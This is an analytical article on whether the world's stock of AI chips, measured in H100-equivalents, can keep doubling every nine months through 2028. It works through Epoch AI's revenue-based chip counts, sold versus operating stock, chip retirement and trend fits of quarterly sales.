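# Extrapolating AI compute doubling times: whether a nine-month doubling of chip stock can last through 2028

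## The claim that AI chip stock doubles every nine months

In writing about artificial intelligence, "compute" means either computing capacity (the number of operations a set of machines can perform per second) or computing work (the total number of operations a job takes). The world's AI computing capacity has grown so fast since 2022 that people who track it usually describe the growth by its doubling time, the number of months it takes to double. Forecasters often assume the doubling will continue. For example, in August 2026 Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in the New York Times that the world's data centers held about 20 million AI chips, up from about 2.4 million in March 2024. They wrote that the number would double roughly every nine months and was on pace to reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. Their numbers came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips, data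 centers and AI models.

The forecast is ambiguous in two ways, and some readings are much more likely to come true than others. "Chip stock" could mean the number of chips or their total computing power. The doubling could also apply either to all chips sold so far or only to those companies buy each quarter.

### What AI chips do

A model like the ones behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers, and nearly all its computation is multiplying and adding them. An AI chip does many of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time. The leading examples in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Nvidia's H100, the Hopper chip, was released in 2022 at a price of $34,000.

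AI chips are used for training and inference. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's numbers until its outputs improve. According to Satariano and colleagues, training a cutting-edge model can take tens of thousands of chips and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and it works best when the chips can exchange data over very fast connections. Inference means running the finished model for its users. Every question to a chatbot requires new computation, and companies can spread this work across many data centers, preferably close to the users.

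A world total includes chips used for both jobs and for much else. Google and Meta, for instance, use many of their chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

### Chips and H100-equivalents

Satariano and colleagues give the 200 million figure twice for the same date, first as a number of chips and later in the article as a number of "H100 equivalents". Only the second matches how Epoch AI measures capacity.

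An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is computing capacity equal to that of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts chips to H100e by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. (An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a format now common in both training and inference.) Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* substitutes 16-bit performance. Older chips count as less than one H100e each, and the A100, which Nvidia sold before the H100, counts as about a third.

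By the end of 2025, the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips, and the capacity sold by then was also about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anyone who wrote "chips" for "H100e" at that point therefore got the size right, but only because weak old chips and strong new ones happened to average about one H100 each. Sales figures that Epoch AI published in January 2026 show that this match could not last. In the first quarter of 2024, companies bought about 1.7 million AI chips with a combined capacity of 0.9 million H100e, or roughly half an H100 per chip. In the third quarter of 2025, they bought 2.7 million chips with a combined capacity of 3.9 million H100e, or 1.4 H100e per chip. Over those eighteen months, the number of chips sold per quarter rose by a little more than half, while the capacity sold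 per quarter more than quadrupled.

It therefore matters a lot whether a forecast for 2028 counts H100e or physical chips. If the average chip in service by then were as powerful as a TPU v7, a stock of 200 million H100e would consist of about 87 million chips. Factories would have to make more than twice as many to reach a stock of 200 million physical chips.

H100e is also calculated from specification sheets, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance. Its accuracy depends on what the chips are used for. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026, Jason Li found that the world's 8-bit chip capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times. The agent measure estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once, so it takes account of memory and the links between chips as well as raw arithmetic. The Russian technology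 site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reported that a single Nvidia GB300 chip has eight times the agent capacity of an H200, though its lead in peak 8-bit operations is far smaller. But when Epoch AI checked the agent measure against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the calculated throughput. For a count of the whole world's capacity, the 8-bit measure is cruder but easier to verify, and the 200 million figure uses it.

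### Stock, additions and doubling time

The chip stock is the total capacity of all AI chips accumulated by a given date, and quarterly additions are the capacity of the chips sold in one quarter. According to Epoch AI's January figures, buyers added 3.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025, which raised the stock from about 12.6 million at the end of June to 16.5 million at the end of September. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips because it reasons that most of the capacity ever sold is recent, so retirements make little difference to the total.

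Some of the chips that have been sold are not yet running, because installation takes time. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. Below, "sold stock" means all chips sold, and "operating stock" means those that are running.

A quantity that doubles every T months grows in one year by a factor of

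g = 2^(12/T)

and the same relation turned round, T = 12 / log₂(g), converts a yearly growth factor back into a doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3× | 10.8× |
| 9 months | 2.5× | 6.3× |
| 12 months | 2.0× | 4.0× |
| 18 months | 1.6× | 2.5× |

Seven months and nine months sound alike, yet after two years the faster rate has produced about 70% more.

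The newspaper's figures show growth from 2.4 million to 20 million, which is 8.3 times, or just over three doublings. If the 20 million figure is for August 2026, those doublings took 29 months, or nine and a half months each, which is close to the published rate. But sales had already brought the stock to about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Measured to that date, the same growth took only 21 months, a doubling time of about seven months. The stock sold by August 2026 must have been well above 20 million, so "now" in the forecast is rather imprecise.

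### Which quantity doubles every nine months

Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a finding by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, dated October 29, 2026, with the headline "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months". Juniewicz and You measured the capacity of the chips sold each quarter rather than the total stock. Epoch AI reported that this new capacity had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023, when the first rush for H100s followed the release of ChatGPT.

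Satariano and colleagues applied the nine-month figure to the stock instead. Their article appeared two months before the October finding, so they may have relied on a separate calculation. The same confusion appears outside newspapers. In January 2026 Epoch AI announced that "total available computing capacity" had been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months, but then explained that it had fitted this trend to quarterly sales.

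Other quantities have similar reported doubling times. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Both figures measure how much hardware companies gather in one place, so the world's total could grow faster or slower than either.

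The chip stock need not grow at the same rate as the yearly additions to it. Suppose the stock grows from 10 units to 30 in the first year, with additions of 20. If additions then grow 2.5 times a year, buyers add 50 units in the second year and 125 in the third. The stock reaches 80 and then 205, growing 2.7 times and then 2.6 times, as its growth rate gradually falls toward that of the additions. If additions instead stay at 20 units a year, the stock still rises, from 30 to 50 to 70. But it grows only 1.7 times in the second year and 1.4 times in the third, so its doubling time lengthens even as the stock keeps rising.

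The measured figures look like the first of these cases. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the stock tripled and new capacity grew 2.7 times over the year before. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the sold stock grew 2.6 times, doubling every 8.7 months. The newspaper's sentence was therefore about right for that year, although the October headline is about something else. It does not follow that the sentence is right for 2027 or 2028.

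The forecast contains three separate claims:

- The additions claim: the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter keeps doubling every nine months.
- The stock claim: the total capacity accumulated so far keeps doubling every nine months.
- The 2028 claim: the stock reaches 200 million H100e by the end of 2028.

If the additions claim holds for long enough, the stock claim also becomes true, as the arithmetic above shows. The stock claim can hold for about a year even if additions grow more slowly than claimed. For example, after a year in which the stock has tripled, additions need to grow only 2.25 times in the next year for the stock to grow 2.5 times. After that, additions must also grow 2.5 times a year for the stock to keep growing at that rate.

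The 2028 claim is that the stock will reach 200 million H100e by a given date, so it depends on the starting point as much as on the growth rate. The sold stock had passed 20 million H100e by August 2026, so it could reach 200 million in time even if it doubled somewhat more slowly than every nine months. The operating stock starts lower and would need longer. Someone could therefore reasonably doubt the additions claim and still expect the stock to reach 200 million in time.

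### What depends on the answer, and what could slow the growth

Many forecasts of AI progress start from compute. The leaders of AI companies have mostly based their plans on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve as developers train them with more data and compute. More compute also lets companies serve more users and run more experiments. A forecaster who assumes that training runs will keep growing also assumes, even if only implicitly, that someone will make and install the necessary chips.

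A leading company can grow faster than the world's stock for a few years by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the operating stock at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's tentative estimate. If their capacity quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, a 20% share would become about 80% within five years. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the total.

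Limits on money, chip production, memory, and power and data centers might slow growth in the total stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes Isabel Juniewicz's June 2026 finding that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of that year. A single company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from three manufacturers. In late 2025, Epoch AI thought memory was perhaps the tightest constraint. The finished chips need electric power and data centers to house them.

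Observers disagree about which of these constraints matters most. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the market research firm SemiAnalysis, discusses bottlenecks in logic chips, memory and power. Satariano and colleagues add financing and public opposition to new data centers. The constraints would also show up differently in the data. A shortage of money, factory capacity or memory would first reduce quarterly additions, because companies could buy fewer chips. A shortage of power might not reduce purchases straight away. It would first widen the gap between the stock of chips sold and the stock in operation, as finished chips waited in warehouses for a grid connection.

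## How the world's AI chips are counted

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI mostly estimates the number by dividing a company's AI chip revenue by a typical price. The method works best for Nvidia, which supplied over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's January 2026 data release *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

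### One Nvidia quarter

The quarter from February to April 2025 is a good example because Nvidia was selling three different kinds of chip. It was replacing its Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) with the B200, from the newer Blackwell generation. It was still selling the H20, a much weaker Hopper chip designed for China.

The calculation starts from the data center revenue that Nvidia reports every quarter. Nvidia divides this into "compute" and "networking", and Epoch AI excludes networking, which covers cables and switches. From February to October 2025, compute made up $111.0 billion of the $131.4 billion in data center revenue, or 84%. In the first three of those months, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips, about 13% of its roughly $35 billion in compute revenue. There is little uncertainty at this stage because the figures come from Nvidia's own accounts.

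Compute revenue also includes some software and cloud rental. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of this revenue comes from hardware, which leaves about $34 billion. That hardware includes more than chips, because Nvidia sells some of its GPUs inside complete servers. In one cost breakdown, an eight-GPU H100 server was priced 38% above the GPUs alone. Most buyers seem to get their servers from other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, so the average markup is probably much smaller. Epoch AI uses wider price ranges to account for the markup.

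Next, Epoch AI splits the revenue among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors. They said Blackwell brought in nearly 70% of compute revenue that quarter, or about $24 billion. Subtracting H20 revenue from the remainder leaves about $5.7 billion for the H100 and H200. An error in this split would not change the result much. If Blackwell's share were five percentage points lower and Hopper's five points higher, the quarter's total would fall by about 50,000 H100e, because the extra Hopper chips would replace most of the lost capacity.

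The prices are harder to pin down. Epoch AI puts the B200 at $33,000 to $42,000, based largely on reported prices for racks of 72 chips, with an allowance for the networking equipment inside them. For the H100 and H200 in 2025 it uses $22,000 to $30,000, and for the H20 $10,000 to $13,000. Dividing revenue by price gives the number of chips, and the last step multiplies each number by the chip's rating in H100e:

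| Chip | Revenue | Number of chips | H100e per chip | Capacity in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $24 billion | 570,000–730,000 | 2.5 | 1.4–1.8 million |
| H100 and H200 | $5.7 billion | 190,000–260,000 | 1 | 190,000–260,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | 350,000–460,000 | 0.15 | 50,000–70,000 |

The middle of these ranges is about 1.3 million chips with a capacity of 1.9 million H100e. H20s make up almost a third of the chips but only about 3% of the capacity. Epoch AI uses a single rating for each Nvidia chip, so converting to H100e doesn't widen the ranges.

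Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters do, so Epoch AI assumes a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter and reassigns the chips to calendar quarters. For January to March 2025, Epoch AI estimated 521,000 B200s, with a 90% range of 444,000 to 609,000. This estimate is lower than the table's figure because it includes January, when Nvidia was selling fewer Blackwell chips.

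There is one good outside check on Epoch AI's model. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. He was counting the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so the second figure corresponds to 3 million GPUs. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. If Huang's numbers are exact and the missing Blackwells were ordinary B200s or B300s, the model's total was too low by about 0.9 million H100e, or roughly 5% of the world's stock at the time.

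Huang's remarks also imply a lower price per chip than Epoch AI's figures do. He put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per GPU. Epoch AI's own split of Nvidia's revenue assigns about $126 billion to Hopper, which would put the price of 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each. Rounding, servers and sales of lesser chips could explain part of the difference. Epoch AI has not fully resolved either discrepancy.

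### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Google does not sell most of its TPUs, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue instead. Broadcom turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from TSMC. It earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65% of that came from custom AI chips rather than networking, and Google probably accounted for around 90% of the custom chip revenue, so Google spent roughly $12 billion on these chips.

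To estimate a TPU's price, Epoch AI adds up the cost of its silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then adds Broadcom's profit. It estimates that a TPU v7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make. Broadcom's margin is probably about 60% but could be from 50% to 65%, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make might sell for $2,000 or for nearly $2,900. Epoch AI's median price for the v7 is $12,000, while one research firm estimated $8,000. The split between TPU versions is also uncertain, because it comes largely from conversations with experts. These uncertainties make the ranges for TPU counts much wider than those for Nvidia chips. For the third quarter of 2025, when v7 production was just starting, Epoch AI estimated between 24,000 and 78,000 v7s.

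Indirect estimates can be far off, as happened with Amazon's chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that there were 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, with a best guess of 2.5 million. This was based on satellite images and company statements, which suggested that two data centers built for Anthropic held about 1.3 million chips, and on an assumption that these were around half of the total. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. The best guess was 1.8 times Amazon's number, an error of about 0.7 million H100e, and Epoch AI now relies mainly on Amazon's number. It still has little evidence about Amazon's other chips. Estimates of how many older chips Amazon added in 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million, and the current method leaves out the newest chip, Trainium3.

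AMD's published data center revenue combines its AI chips with ordinary server processors. The company disclosed that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for most quarters since, Epoch AI has had to estimate their share of that revenue. Its estimate for the second quarter of 2025 ranges from 25% to 40%. Prices are also uncertain. The MI325X might sell for $10,000 or $20,000, and at the lower price the same revenue would mean twice as many chips.

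For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates, which vary widely. SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025 and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000. The US Commerce Department gave 200,000, but may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI settled on 800,000, or about 530,000 H100e. Even if the true number were half that, the error would be under 3% of the more than 10 million H100e sold that year by the companies Epoch AI tracks.

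Another Chinese designer, Cambricon, publishes the number of chips it sells. After removing small chips meant for other devices, Epoch AI gets about 110,000 AI chips for 2025. This figure is one of the best documented in the database, but it adds little to the total because each chip is only about a quarter as powerful as an H100.

Epoch AI's database leaves out the chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, Intel's Gaudi, and the products of startups such as Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. Epoch AI believes that together these make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably old models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. The database also excludes gaming GPUs, although some people run AI models on them. It starts in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2024 for most other companies, which makes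 little difference because earlier volumes were small.

Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for a single chip model in a single quarter run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times it. When Epoch AI adds the chips together, unrelated errors partly cancel out, but a shared error, such as assuming too high a price for every Blackwell model, would not.

### The stock at different dates

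Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from January 2026 add up to 2.5 million H100e sold by the end of March 2024. The number of physical chips by then was about 4.9 million. The New York Times used a starting figure of 2.4 million for March 2024, so its "chips" were H100e.

| Date | Sold stock in H100e |
|---|---|
| End of March 2024 | 2.5 million |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 million |
| End of June 2025 | 12.6 million |
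| End of September 2025 | 16.5 million |
| End of 2025 | about 20 million |
| End of June 2026 | about 32–33 million |

The first four rows come from the January release and still include the high estimate for Amazon, which adds about 0.4 million H100e to the June 2025 total. The figure for the end of 2025 is from Epoch AI's later method. The last row uses the finding, published in November 2026, that the stock grew 2.6-fold in the year after June 2025. Multiplying the June 2025 stock of 12.6 million by 2.6 gives 33 million, or 32 million with the Amazon correction.

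Epoch AI last updated the database on November 24, 2026, and some of its estimates extend beyond June. Broadcom's TPU shipments reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. The sold stock must therefore have passed 34 million H100e by the end of September, even without that quarter's Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI's data also includes a total of 20.2 million H100e dated March 31, 2026, which does not fit this series. If the stock was already about 20 million at the end of 2025 and 32 million by June 2026, it should have been about 25 million in March. The most likely explanation is that the March total includes only part of the quarter's data. Epoch AI labels an entry with the quarter's last day even when it has data for only part of that quarter. In the January release, for example, entries dated up to December 31, 2025 add up to 18.1 million H100e, but the Nvidia data stopped on October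 26, the Google data stopped on November 2, and AMD's fourth quarter was missing.

The 20.2 million is therefore probably the stock sold by about the end of 2025, perhaps with a few weeks of 2026 included. If installation takes about three months, it is also a reasonable estimate of the chips running on March 31, 2026.

### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI tries to count chips that have reached their buyers, whether or not anyone has switched them on, but the figures it relies on cover chips at different stages. The figures for Google cover chips that Broadcom has manufactured, while Amazon described its 1.4 million Trainium2s as "landed", which could mean either delivered or running.

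To estimate the operating stock, one can take the sold stock from a few months earlier. That is how Epoch AI got its figures of 16 million and 12 million H100e for the end of 2025, with delays of one and two quarters. For a stock that doubles every nine months, the operating share after a delay of L months is

operating stock / sold stock = 2^(−L/9)

If cumulative sales double every nine months, 79% of the chips sold to date would be in operation with a three-month delay between sale and use, and 63% with a six-month delay. These shares are close to Epoch AI's 80% and 60%. By the same reasoning, of the 32 to 33 million H100e sold by mid-2026, about 25 million would be in operation with a three-month delay and 20 million with a six-month delay.

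If the delay between sale and operation stays the same, the operating stock grows as fast as the sold stock did a few months before. If installation starts to take longer, the operating stock will grow more slowly than that. The gap between the two stocks narrows when growth slows, because a smaller share of the chips is new. With a doubling time of 18 months, a three-month delay would leave 89% of the sold stock in operation.

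### Retired chips

Epoch AI thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, though estimates vary. Including retired chips inflates the total only slightly for now, because buyers had acquired only about 0.6 million H100e by the end of June 2023. If all of those chips went out of use after exactly three years, the stock in mid-2026 would be about 2% smaller.

How much retirement matters later depends on how fast the stock is growing. If the sold stock grows by a factor g each year and chips last L years, the retired share is g^(−L):

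| Yearly growth of the sold stock | Retired share, three-year life | Retired share, six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 6% | 0.4% |
| 1.5× | 30% | 9% |

The assumed lifespan of a chip makes a difference by the end of 2028. If chips lasted three years, all of the roughly 20 million H100e sold through 2025 would be gone by then, equal to a tenth of the forecast 200 million. If they lasted six years, the loss would be under 0.3 million, because only the chips sold in 2022 would be old enough.

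### Capacity for running AI agents

H100e measures arithmetic, but a chip running an AI agent often has to wait for data from memory or other chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's measure of agent capacity, the Inference Performance Index, to account for these delays.

The Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* describes the standard job that the index assumes. The model has already processed 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps the results in memory, and each request adds about 1,000 more. The chip does fairly little new arithmetic for each request, but it has to store and repeatedly read a lot of earlier material. The score also depends on whether the chip can calculate with less precise numbers.

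Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while the stock's capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Uncertainty about shipments cannot explain a difference this large. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which by mid-2026 supplied half of the world's 8-bit capacity but 73% of its estimated agent capacity.

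The index is calculated from hardware specifications and doesn't account for how well the software works. This probably helps explain why the GB300, the most powerful version of Blackwell, reached only about half its calculated throughput on Kimi K3. The growth rate would be unaffected if every chip fell short by the same proportion, but a single test of one chip cannot show whether they do.

Measurements of real chips suggest that H100e leaves out something important. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* compares chips on a coding-agent task, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second. Nvidia's B200 produced 3,976 tokens per second per chip, and its B300 produced 6,083, or 8,047 when installed in a 72-chip rack. AMD's MI355X produced 1,622. Epoch AI rates all three chips at about 2.5 H100e, yet the fastest setup produced about five times as much per chip as the slowest. Software may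 account for some of the difference.

Epoch AI expects agent capacity to grow more slowly. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 had 3.3 times the agent capacity of those sold a year earlier. That is less than the stock's 4.6-fold growth, so the stock's growth rate should fall unless sales speed up again. The gain from Hopper to Blackwell was also unusually large. A GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of an H200, while Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, should have only about 2.2 times that of a GB300.

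## Estimating the doubling time from past sales

Forecasters estimate a doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to past sales. Epoch AI's two main growth rates, 3.3 times a year and 2.5 times a year, both come from quarterly additions. They differ mainly because the higher rate includes 2023, when additions grew about sixfold.

### Fitting a straight line

If additions grow at a constant rate, the capacity sold in quarter t is

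A(t) = A₀ · e^(bt)

where A₀ is the capacity sold in the starting quarter and b is the growth rate per quarter. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

ln A(t) = ln A₀ + bt

which is a straight line with slope b. The doubling time is ln 2 / b. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 100 to 200 counts as much as a rise from 2,000 to 4,000. Without the logarithm, the last few quarters would almost entirely determine the curve, because they are so much larger than the rest.

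Adding up the chips in Epoch AI's January 2026 release gives these totals for the fourteen quarters with complete Nvidia data:

| Quarter | Additions (thousand H100e) | Natural logarithm | Growth over a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 71 | 4.27 | |
| Q3 2022 | 74 | 4.30 | |
| Q4 2022 | 91 | 4.51 | |
| Q1 2023 | 117 | 4.76 | |
| Q2 2023 | 245 | 5.50 | 3.4× |
| Q3 2023 | 394 | 5.98 | 5.3× |
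| Q4 2023 | 534 | 6.28 | 5.9× |
| Q1 2024 | 925 | 6.83 | 7.9× |
| Q2 2024 | 1,119 | 7.02 | 4.6× |
| Q3 2024 | 1,361 | 7.22 | 3.5× |
| Q4 2024 | 1,903 | 7.55 | 3.6× |
| Q1 2025 | 2,718 | 7.91 | 2.9× |
| Q2 2025 | 3,047 | 8.02 | 2.7× |
| Q3 2025 | 3,892 | 8.27 | 2.9× |

The best-fitting line is the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is 0.341 per quarter, so the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.341 = 2.03 quarters, or about six months. Over a year, additions grow by a factor of e^(4 × 0.341) = 3.9.

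Epoch AI used the same method but got growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. Its data contain two incomplete quarters, the first of 2022 and the last of 2025. The total for the last quarter of 2025 is only 1.5 million H100e, which makes sales appear to have fallen by 60%. Including both incomplete quarters lowers the result from 3.9 to 3.4, so Epoch AI probably left them in. It may also have used a slightly earlier version of the data.

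### The published estimates

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for chip sales and stock, and they cover different quantities and periods:

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity of Nvidia chips (a stock) | 2019 to 2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Quarterly additions, all major designers | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3× (range 2.7 to 4.1) | 7 months (range 6 to 8) |
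| Quarterly additions | 2023 | about 6× | under 5 months |
| Quarterly additions | since 2024 | about 2.5× | 9 months |
| Sold stock, all major designers | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6× | 8.7 months |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, a separate trend from the rates above.

A stock of chips can grow at a very different rate from the additions to it. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's installed capacity grew about 1.7 times between the end of 2022 and the end of 2023, while additions were growing about sixfold. Older Ampere chips such as the A100 still made up 62% of installed capacity at the end of 2023. The surge in sales showed up in the stock a year later, when installed capacity grew 2.7 times.

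### How much 2023 matters

Additions barely grew during 2022, then rose from 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of that year to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Companies were spending far more on chips that were only slightly better value. Spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $15.5 billion in the fourth, in 2025 dollars, according to Epoch AI. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024.

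A trend that starts before or during this surge is steeper than one that starts after it. Fitting the line to the same data from different starting points, always ending in the third quarter of 2025, gives:

| First quarter included | Number of quarters | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 14 | 3.9× | 6.1 months |
| Q1 2023 | 11 | 3.7× | 6.3 months |
| Q3 2023 | 9 | 3.1× | 7.3 months |
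| Q1 2024 | 7 | 2.7× | 8.3 months |

A change in coverage also distorts the longer fits. Epoch AI's figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024, and these companies supplied a quarter of the additions it counted in the first three months of that year. Some of the apparent jump at the start of 2024 therefore comes from better coverage. Additions from Nvidia and Google alone in those months were 5.9 times those of a year earlier, compared with 7.9 times when all companies are included.

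The missing data may affect the growth rate more than Epoch AI expected. Leaving out AMD, Amazon and Huawei throughout lowers the fourteen-quarter estimate from 3.9 to 3.6 times a year. Using only Nvidia lowers it to 3.3, although that could also be because Nvidia's competitors grew faster. From 2024 onward, the choice of designers hardly matters, because the estimate is 2.7 times a year both for Nvidia alone and for all the designers together.

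The period since 2024 is the better guide for a forecast to 2028. Its data are more complete, and the industry is unlikely to quadruple its spending in nine months again, as it did earlier when it started from very low sales. But the period covers only a few quarters.

### Signs of slower growth

The January data show no slowdown between the start of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. A curved line fits those seven quarters no better than a straight one.

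In October 2026, Epoch AI found some evidence that growth had kept slowing since 2024, but the evidence was not statistically significant. With so few quarters of data, ordinary scatter could have produced the apparent slowing.

The stock figures also suggest that growth in yearly additions is slowing. They imply that buyers added about 3 million H100e in the year to mid-2024, about 9 million in the next year and about 20 million in the year after that. Yearly additions tripled in the year to mid-2025 but grew only about 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2026. If additions keep growing 2.2-fold a year, they will double every ten and a half months, and eventually so will the stock. Epoch AI has revised some of its estimates since January, so the 2.2 could be off by a few tenths.

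Epoch AI suggested that the slowdown might be a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Its buyers were moving from the B200 to the B300, which has the same H100e rating but cost $43,000 rather than $37,000 in the January data. Some were also switching from older, less cost-effective Hopper chips. These two changes roughly cancelled out, so Nvidia was selling about as much 8-bit capacity per dollar as a year earlier.

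Nvidia's sales of computing capacity should therefore have grown about as fast as its revenue. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter ending in July 2026, up 117% from a year earlier. This 2.2-fold growth is close to the growth in yearly additions for the whole industry.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reported that data center revenue reached $107.6 billion in the following quarter, which ended October 25. This was up 21% from the previous quarter and 110% from a year earlier, compared with yearly growth of 66% in the same quarter of 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments.

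These figures are in dollars, and doubling in a year is slower than the 2.5-times annual growth implied by a nine-month doubling time. Whether the capacity Nvidia sold kept up with that trend depends on how much capacity Rubin provides per dollar. Without Rubin, data center revenue was about $88 billion, or 1.7 times the $51.2 billion of a year earlier. If the other chips provided as much capacity per dollar as before, and networking's share of revenue stayed the same, Rubin would have to provide about twice as much capacity per dollar as Blackwell for total capacity sold to have grown 2.5 times. Rubin was still less than a fifth of data center revenue, so its effect should increase as it replaces Blackwell.

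Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs grew even faster. Epoch AI found that the total capacity shipped doubled from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the average chip was about a fifth more powerful. Doubling every quarter would mean growing sixteenfold in a year, which cannot last.

The increase looks much more ordinary when compared with a year earlier. In the January data, TPU additions were about 0.8 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025, so they grew 2.5-fold in a year. If Epoch AI was using Broadcom's fiscal quarters, which end about two months before the calendar ones, the growth was closer to 2.9-fold. TPU additions in the second quarter of 2026 were only about 1.6 times those of a year earlier, so the doubling partly made up for a weak period.

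Broadcom's revenue gives more reason for optimism. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reported AI semiconductor revenue of $16.7 billion for the company's third fiscal quarter, 3.2 times the figure a year earlier. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion in the next quarter. This revenue includes networking equipment and chips for customers other than Google, so it cannot be converted directly into a number of TPUs. Chief executive Hock Tan said the AI business could double in 2027, which would be slower growth than in 2026.

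The evidence suggests that growth in additions fell below 2.5 times a year in the first half of 2026 and then picked up. A temporary lull explains this better than a lasting slowdown does, but one strong quarter each at Nvidia and Broadcom is not enough to show that additions will keep doubling every nine months.

### Why the rate is less certain than the fit suggests

Fitting a line to the seven quarters from early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 gives a 90% range for growth of 2.5 to 3.0 times a year. This range is less precise than it looks, because the calculation assumes that each quarter is a separate measurement with independent error, and Epoch AI's quarterly figures don't meet that assumption.

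Each of Nvidia's fiscal quarters overlaps two calendar quarters, so a mistake in one affects two of Epoch AI's quarterly figures. For some companies, the quarterly figures are a total for a longer period divided evenly. The January data include exactly 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 125,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in every quarter of 2024. These figures don't show how sales changed during the year, but they make the line look smoother.

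An error that affects many quarters can change the estimated growth rate only if its proportional size varies between quarters. If Epoch AI overestimated every quarter by 20%, all the logarithms would be too high by the same amount, and the slope would still be correct. Epoch AI's downward correction to the Trainium2 count had almost this effect, since reducing Amazon's figures by the same proportion in every quarter leaves growth since 2024 at 2.7 times a year.

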